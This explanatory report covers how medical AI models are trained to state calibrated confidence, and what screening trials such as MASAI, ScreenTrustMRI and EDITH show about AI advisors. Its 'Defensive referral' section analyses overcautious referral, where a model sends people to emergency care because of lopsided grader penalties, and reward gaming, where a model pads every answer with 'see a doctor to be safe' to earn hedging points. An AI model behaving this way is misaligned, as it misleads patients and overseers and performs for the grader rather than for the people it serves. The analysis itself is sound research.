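Arora and colleagues also used the game Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game and can't be undone. Avoiding every mine without finishing the board counted as the fallback. Giving this outcome a reward of 0.5 reduced losses from 17.0% to 6.0% of games and raised completed games from 67.4% to 77.4%. Without the fallback reward, most losses came late in the game, when a safe move no longer earned a reward but a gamble still might. Caution improved success here, possibly because safer early moves left the model in better positions. The ordinary training method collapsed again, and its model never finished a board.

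### Collapse onto round numbers

Models often state confidence in a few round numbers, such as 80% or 90%. Suppose a model gives its highest confidence, 90%, to 300 answers, of which 8% are wrong. A user who tolerates at most 5% errors has to reject all 300, even if 200 of them are very reliable, because they all have the same stated confidence.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rewards for single answers encourage this, since each one pushes confidence towards 0 or 100%. Their method, CARE, compares answers with each other:

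1. The model answers 12 questions 32 times each, with a confidence for every answer.
2. The program sorts all 384 answers by confidence and finds the cutoff that accepts the most answers while keeping errors among them within a chosen limit, such as 5%.
3. Right answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it earn a reward. The opposite placements lose one.

Two more rewards encourage the model to use the whole scale and to avoid repeating the same values. The table shows coverage, defined here as the share of questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer with an error rate of at most 5%.

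| Training and test | Squared-error reward | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, tested on maths | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Maths, tested on other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Document questions, tested on the same kind | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Document questions, tested on other subjects | 12.3% | 23.6% |

The gains came partly from using finer numbers. Without the reward for using the whole scale, coverage in the first row fell from 42.4% to 20.1%. The gains only partly carried over to a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, whose coverage on maths at the 5% limit rose from zero to 0.7%.

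Coverage at a fixed error rate is a poor target for a rare disease, because a model can reach full coverage by answering "no disease" for everyone. The finding about round numbers applies more directly, because a model that states only 0%, 5% or 10% can't place a patient above or below the 2% threshold for a breast biopsy.

### Medical images and unfamiliar cases

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two models to state their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions about medical images. They ran each question ten times and used the share of right answers as the target for the model's confidence. They also replaced some images with a black rectangle and swapped the wrong answer options for others. If removing the image made a model less accurate, its confidence had to fall by the same amount. This discourages a model from stating high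 confidence in an answer it guessed from the text.

The results for one of the models, MedGemma-4B, before and after training were:

| Question set | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA, used for training | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA, new to the model | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA, new and hardest | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

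On the hardest set of questions, the model learned to be less confident overall, but its confidence still didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. No other method tested produced confidence that did. A doctor could use such confidence as a warning about the whole set, but not to decide which answers to check.

Senoglu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls confidence towards 50%, to stop it from collapsing to the extremes. Copying this penalty to train disease probabilities would be harmful, because 50% is a sensible expression of doubt about an answer but an alarming risk of disease. In one configuration, the squared error had a weight of 0.7 and the pull towards 50% had a weight of 0.3. With those two terms alone, a model would score best by stating a 16% risk for a patient whose actual risk is 2%.

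Good calibration can also disappear when the questions change. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave their maths-trained model a set of factual questions, and it answered about 6% correctly. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 on maths to 0.46, although the untrained model did far worse at 0.82. They also tried reading confidence from a part of the training system that predicts the reward. That method had the lowest error on maths, 0.06, but its error on the factual questions was 0.67, higher than the trained model's 0.46.

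These tests changed the subject matter, but a hospital is more likely to see the same disease in different patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives an example from intensive care, using an established score that predicts death in hospital. The score ranked African American patients by risk better than it ranked white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost correct for white patients. The sample was too small to generalise from.

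Refitting the probabilities on local cases may help. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues found that 50 to 100 examples were nearly enough to correct one language model's confidence on factual questions. That model was right about 12% of the time, so even 50 examples included several right answers, but 100 patients screened for a disease with a 1% base rate would include only about one case. The correction also couldn't supply missing knowledge. Afterwards, the model scored close to zero, no better than always abstaining.

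### Defensive referral

A model can also learn to send people to emergency care mainly because its graders penalise misses more than false alarms. If a grader deducts 10 points for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless referral, the model scores best by referring everyone with more than a 9% chance of an emergency. This behaviour is correct if 10 to 1 is the intended ratio of penalties, but defensive if nobody chose the ratio or if the training cases differ from real patients.

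HealthBench, OpenAI's set of graded health conversations, shows where such a ratio could enter training. *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger collection of medical tests, lists emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty among HealthBench's seven themes. One part of HealthBench has 3,671 examples with 34 criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviours such as emergency referral. A judge marks each answer against the criteria. HealthBench is a test, but a developer could use the same kind of marking as a reward.

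Its conversations include people who don't need emergency care, so graders can penalise needless referrals as well as misses. But even equal penalties can produce a defensive model if emergencies are too common in the training cases. In an invented example, half of the training conversations are emergencies, compared with 2% of conversations with real users. With equal penalties, the model learns to refer when the chance of an emergency is above 50%. By the base-rate correction, symptoms that mean a 50% chance in training mean only a 2% chance among real users, so the model would act as if a miss were 49 times worse than a needless referral. With the 10-to-1 grader, it would refer people with a risk of just 0.2%.

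This arithmetic doesn't show that existing models became defensive in this way. A direct test would train copies of one model with different penalties and count both kinds of error. Current models are too cautious in some tests and not cautious enough in others, and these mixed results can't settle the question.

HealthBench's uncertainty theme carries a similar risk. It rewards appropriate hedging when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain. A judge can see whether an answer expresses doubt, but can't tell from one conversation whether a stated 5% risk comes true in 5% of cases. If the scoring doesn't penalize needless hedging, a model can gain points by adding "see a doctor to be safe" to every answer, and patients who do need a doctor would have no reason to take the phrase seriously.

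Developers can avoid much of this by using a proper scoring rule to score the model's risk estimates against patients' outcomes, and letting the hospital set the threshold for referral. Such a rule rewards the model for reporting the true risk of an emergency, however harmful a missed one would be. If graders have to score the final advice instead, the developer should publish the points for each kind of error and the share of emergencies among the training cases. A hospital needs both to work out how heavily the model has learned to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals.

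## What have clinical trials shown, and what do they leave untested?

Experiments with cases on a screen show how people respond to an AI's finding, but only a trial with patients can show whether the finding leads to fewer late diagnoses or more needless biopsies. Much of the trial evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes are large and cancer registries record what happens to women who are not recalled.

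### MASAI

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the images.

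The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. They tend to be aggressive, and they show what screening failed to find.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

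According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Specificity was the same with and without AI, so false positives did not rise.

MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, tested whether AI-supported screening led to over 20% more interval cancers than standard screening, a margin chosen in advance. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its target because the upper limit was below 20%. The result rules out a large increase in interval cancers but does not establish a reduction.

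Setting the margin required a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A 20% increase would have meant about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers were willing to accept that from a method that saves radiologists' time. A woman who gains nothing from the saved time might set a stricter limit.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. In that group, 75 were invasive and 38 were large, compared with 89 and 48 in the control group. These comparisons are only descriptive, and the numbers are small.

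### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

A 29% rise in detected cancers sounds like a clear benefit, but some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The published sensitivities make it possible to work out roughly how many cancers screening found in each group:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | about 338 | about 262 | 76 more |
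| Found between screenings | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |
| Total | about 420 | about 355 | 65 more |

The AI group had about 65 more cancers in total. The totals would have been about equal if screening had only caught cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the women in the AI group had many more cancers to begin with, so most of the 65 were probably either found more than two years early or overdiagnosed.

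Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is consistent with the AI finding dangerous cancers early, but a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused the woman any trouble can look the same.

The next screening round could help distinguish the two explanations. If the AI found dangerous cancers early, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the standard group. If the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, the AI group's excess should persist. The comparison works only if the standard group is still screened without AI, because AI-supported screening would find the same kind of harmless tumours in those women and erase the excess. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, so this comparison may soon be impossible.

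The extra cancers also inflate the AI group's sensitivity, which is the share of known cancers that screening found. A tumour that stays silent in the standard group isn't counted as a known cancer, so it doesn't lower that group's sensitivity. Without the 65 extra cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77%, still above the standard group's 73.8% but by less than half the published gap.

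MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also compared two complete screening procedures, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the score, the marks on the images or the choice of one reader or two.

### ScreenTrustMRI

In MASAI the AI affected how closely radiologists looked at a mammogram. In ScreenTrustMRI, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, it sent women with normal mammograms for another test. The software, AISmartDensity, combines signs of cancer, underlying risk and how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, describe what followed:

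| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Mammograms scored by the AI | 59,354 |
| Very high score after a normal mammogram | 4,103 |
| Invited | 3,821 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,315 |
| Randomly assigned to an MRI | 663 |
| Had the MRI | 559 |
| MRI showed something that needed checking | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Had cancer | 36 |

The other 652 women continued with ordinary screening. About 6% of the women scanned had a biopsy that found no cancer (35 of the 71 biopsies). Another 24 women, about 4% of those scanned, were left with an unresolved finding. They had no biopsy, nearly always because ultrasound could not locate the finding, and most of them faced repeat MRIs over two years.

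The MRI categories were a poor guide to risk. "Probably benign" on a mammogram should mean a cancer risk below 2%, but of the 54 women whose MRIs were put in that category, 7 (13%) had cancer. A doctor who assumed the label meant the same on an MRI would have understated the risk more than sixfold.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in November 2026. The main outcome was early detection failure. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast* (Hall, 2026) defines this as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, such failures occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

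That large reduction rests on about 17 women in one group and 3 in the other. A rough calculation from those counts puts the true reduction between 40% and 97%. The trial was also smaller than the 2,500 participants planned in its MedPath registry entry, *Image Analysis With Artificial Intelligence to Increase Precision in Breast Cancer Screening*.

The definition of failure may also favour the MRI group. About a quarter of the cancers found by the extra MRI measured 17 mm or more, and three had spread to lymph nodes, so several should have met the definition. The total of about three failures is too low to include them, so the outcome seems to count only cancers found after the extra scan. If eight MRI-detected cancers met the definition and were counted, the rate would rise from about 5 to about 17 per 1,000, still below 26. The benefit is probably real, because finding a 20 mm tumour at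 once is better than finding it two years later, but the fivefold difference may overstate it.

If we combine the interim biopsy counts with the final rates, offering 1,000 such women an MRI would avoid about 21 early detection failures and lead to about 53 biopsies that find no cancer, or 2.5 for each failure avoided. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff, but it leaves out the scans themselves, the unresolved findings and any overdiagnosis. The MRIs found 36 cancers but prevented only about 14 failures. Some of the other 22 cancers might have been found in time at the next mammogram, or might never have caused harm.

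In *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, Gudmundsson (2026) reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to see whether earlier detection reduces deaths. They have not yet studied cost-effectiveness, and the software is not approved for clinical use.

In the same article's final count, the AI rated 4,555 of 59,810 women as high-risk, somewhat more than in the interim report. Among the rest, just under 3 per 1,000, or about 160 women, had a delayed diagnosis. About 119 delayed diagnoses would be expected among the high-risk women if none had an MRI. In that case, more than half of all delayed diagnoses would occur in women the AI did not select.

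ScreenTrustMRI randomised women with high AI scores to MRI or no MRI. It shows that MRI helped these women, but it did not test AI against other ways of choosing who gets an MRI. Salim and colleagues argue that AI also selects better than breast density, the traditional criterion, because MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in their trial, compared with 16.5 in the Dutch trial DENSE, which selected women by density. The difference is large enough to be persuasive, but the two trials enrolled different populations in different countries.

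### EDITH

An English trial that began in November 2026 should answer some of these questions. EDITH will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three arms:

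- two human readers, as now
- one human reader, followed by AI that looks for cancers the reader missed
- AI first, with one human reader if the score is low and two if it is high

In the third arm, images with a very high score always go to arbitration, where another expert or a panel makes the final decision. In all three arms, at least one person reads each mammogram.

The researchers randomise by clinic day, so all the women screened at a centre on one day get the same method. Women are included unless they opt out. This matters because only about a third of the women invited to ScreenTrustMRI agreed to take part, and volunteers may differ from women who decline.

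EDITH tests its two main outcomes differently. The researchers consider one extra cancer found per 1,000 women a meaningful difference, and they will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000, a margin they agreed with patient representatives. An arm with exactly one extra cancer found and two extra recalls per 1,000 would produce one extra false alarm for each extra cancer. This is stricter than ordinary screening, such as the Dutch programme that Verboom and colleagues studied, where radiologists recalled between two and three women without cancer for each cancer they found.

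The trial also includes women whose mammograms the AI can't read, for instance because of breast implants. Two people read these mammograms instead, but the women still count in the arm to which the researchers assigned them. Leaving them out would make the AI look better than it would be in use.

The trial will track interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screening. Researchers need these figures to investigate overdiagnosis, but they will arrive well after the first results. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

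### What a retrospective study can't show

Most AI advisors have much weaker evidence. In a retrospective study, researchers run the AI on old scans and compare its answers with known diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian example with 30,724 exams. Sending only scans with high AI scores to a second reader could have cut the reading work by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the scans as they did before, and researchers can't check that with old records.

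In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted ACR TI-RADS and Bethesda-like Risk Prediction* (2026), Yildirim, Tekcan Sanli and colleagues tested TRAICK, an AI tool that assesses thyroid nodules on ultrasound, on 52 nodules with inconclusive biopsies. Doctors often remove such nodules to find out what they are, and many prove harmless. Yildirim and colleagues state that they did not assess whether TRAICK changes decisions, repeat biopsies, surgery rates or patient outcomes.

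Their figures show why that matters. TRAICK was right about 71% of the nodules and the more accurate of two radiologists about 62%. Suppose surgeons had operated only on nodules that the AI or the radiologist rated as suspicious:

| | Cancers missed (of 23) | Operations on nodules that were not cancer (of 29) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAICK | 5 | 10 |
| More accurate radiologist | 2 | 18 |

Following TRAICK would have avoided eight needless operations but missed three more cancers. That would have been better only for patients who consider a missed thyroid cancer less than 2.7 times as bad as needless surgery. Some patients might, since many thyroid cancers grow slowly, but TRAICK's higher accuracy is not enough to show that it is the better guide. The difference in missed cancers could also be due to chance.

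Surgeons had removed all 52 nodules. Another 35 patients with inconclusive biopsies had no operation, so their true diagnoses are unknown. This is the verification bias described earlier. As a result, 44% of the nodules tested were cancer, compared with an expected 13% to 34% for inconclusive biopsies.

TRAICK also gives no probabilities. One of its outputs is a category from the numbered scale that laboratories use for thyroid biopsies, in which a higher number means a higher risk of cancer. In this study, 2 of the 13 nodules that TRAICK put in category II were cancerous, and none of the 7 in category III were. These groups are too small to show that TRAICK's categories are in the wrong order, but a surgeon couldn't safely assume that its category II carries the same low risk as a laboratory's.

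### Has anyone randomised the wording?

MASAI, ScreenTrustMRI and EDITH compare screening with and without AI, or women with and without an MRI. None of them compares different ways for the same AI to convey its uncertainty.

Laboratory experiments have done so, including those by Jabbour, Lester, Khanna and their colleagues. But participants made their decisions from a description or a photograph, and no patient had a procedure as a result.

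Randomising presentation alone has a precedent in real screening. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) sets out a randomised trial that varies the order in which readers see mammograms but keeps the images and readers the same. Sian Taylor-Phillips also co-leads EDITH.

### A trial of how to convey uncertainty

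A similar trial could test an AI advisor for lung nodules. Every hospital would use the same version of the model, with the same threshold for considering a biopsy, and only the report would differ. This is what a doctor would read about a nodule with a 5% risk of cancer:

| Format | Report | When the AI is too uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Suspicious nodule. This hospital considers a biopsy for suspicious nodules." | It gives its best label |
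| Probability | "5% chance of cancer. This hospital considers a biopsy from 5%." | It gives its best estimate |
| Probability with deferral | The same as above | "No estimate. This does not mean that the nodule is harmless." A named chest radiologist reviews the scan within two working days |

Comparing the first two formats would test the value of a number, and comparing the last two would test the value of deferral.

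It would be better for each hospital to use the three formats one at a time, for six months each, in random order. Randomising individual patients would be a mistake, because a doctor who sees "5%" on one report and "suspicious" on the next soon learns what the label means. EDITH's method of randomising by clinic day has the same problem here, because the specialists who decide on biopsies see nodule patients repeatedly over months and would see all three formats in the same week.

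Some memory would still carry over from one period to the next. This would make the formats' effects look more alike, so a harmful format could appear no worse than the others. The same would happen if doctors ignored the reports. The researchers should therefore record who opened each report and check whether the results are the same for the first six months alone.

The trial should count invasive procedures on people who turn out not to have cancer, which are the main harm of false alarms, and delayed diagnoses, which are the main harm of misses. A diagnosis is delayed if the cancer was present on the scan but doctors diagnosed it more than six months later. Specialists who don't know which format the hospital used should judge both outcomes. The researchers should also record collapsed lungs, waiting times after deferral, missed appointments and the stage of every cancer. If doctors found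 more early cancers with one format but no fewer late ones, that would suggest overdiagnosis.

Cancer registries should supply two years of outcomes for every patient with a nodule of 9 to 30 mm, including those the AI rated as low-risk and those who never came back. Without these data, cancers in patients who never came back could go uncounted, and a format that discouraged follow-up would seem to miss fewer cancers than it did. Opt-out consent, as in EDITH, would keep the patients representative.

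**How many patients.** For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed for each format is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates under the two formats, and d is the difference that the trial should detect or rule out. Suppose that 8% of patients have a needless procedure with the label, and that a fall to 6% would be worth having. Suppose also that 1.5% have a delayed cancer with either format, and that the trial should rule out a rise of half a percentage point.

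Patients at the same hospital resemble each other, so each one adds less information than the formula assumes. If each hospital contributes 100 patients per format, and outcomes correlate at 0.01 within a period and 0.008 between periods, the trial needs 1 + 99 × 0.01 − 100 × 0.008 = 1.19 times as many patients.

| Question | Patients per format by the formula | After allowing for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
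| Do needless procedures fall from 8% to 6%? | 2,550 | 3,030 |
| Do delayed cancers rise by less than 0.5 points? | 9,270 | 11,030 |

The trial would need about 111 hospitals and 33,000 patients, or about a fifth more if the researchers compared both new formats with the label and used a stricter statistical standard to account for the two comparisons. If each hospital used only one format throughout, the multiplier would be 1.99 and the trial would need more than 500 hospitals. All the rates and correlations are assumptions, which researchers should replace with estimates from a pilot study.

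The safety question determines how many patients the trial needs, because delayed cancers are rare. A margin of half a percentage point is small enough to detect a serious problem. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed was 11 percentage points higher after the AI deferred than without AI. About one patient in ten has lung cancer, so if deferral had the same effect on these cancers, the share of patients with a delayed cancer would rise by 1.1 points, more than twice the margin.

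But a margin that allows five more delayed cancers per 1,000 patients is too loose to show that a format does more good than harm. A 5% biopsy threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless procedure. If a delayed cancer counts as a miss, avoiding 20 needless procedures per 1,000 patients would offset only about one delayed cancer. Ruling out an increase of one delayed cancer per 1,000 would take about 230,000 patients per format, slightly more than in each arm of EDITH, even before accounting for differences between hospitals.

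The smaller trial would still be worth running because it would detect a format that causes serious harm and could measure needless procedures well. To detect smaller differences between formats, a national screening programme could randomly vary the wording of its reports and track outcomes through its existing registries.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

US law treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, which gives developers a reason to show explanations. However, in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive, so doctors who can read the AI's reasons may still miss its mistakes.

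The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and give users the information they need to interpret its output. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has since proposed delaying and loosening them. None of these duties requires an advisor to show a probability for each patient or to abstain when its prediction is uncertain.

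Four reporting standards say what researchers should disclose. They are checklists for publications, not conditions for using a product:

| Standard | Type of study | What researchers should report about uncertainty and changes |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Small, early studies in live care | Errors, how far users followed the AI, and any changes to it during the study |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Thresholds, whether the researchers set them in advance, and how they handled indeterminate results |
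| TRIPOD+AI | Prediction models | Calibration, confidence intervals, the choice of any threshold, and any updating of the model |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | The AI's version, the form of its output, how people used it, and the handling of unusable inputs |

These lists cover abstention only indirectly, as an indeterminate result or an unusable input. A study can also follow them fully without answering the main question. Yildirim and colleagues followed STARD-AI and set their thresholds in advance, but their study can't show whether TRAICK would spare anyone an operation. Researchers who test an advisor that abstains should report the share of cases it answered, its errors on those cases, and what happened to the patients whose cases it didn't answer.

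Changing a threshold can matter as much as replacing the model, since lowering it from 5% to 3% changes who has a biopsy even if every probability stays the same. In the United States, a developer can describe planned changes in a "predetermined change control plan". In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of each change, the method for testing it and an assessment of its risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need one. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the developer specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

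A fixed cutoff can also flag a different share of people than expected. The ScreenTrustMRI researchers set theirs to select the top 8% of women in earlier data, and it selected 6.9% in the interim analysis. The share may shift as the scanners or the patients change, so a hospital needs to monitor it as well as the software's version.

Trials take so long that the version of the AI they tested may no longer be on sale when the results appear. The MASAI breast screening trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its interval cancer results in 2026. Before switching to an update, a hospital could run both versions on the same stored scans and count how many patients move above or below the threshold for action. If many do, good results for the old version are weak evidence for the new one.
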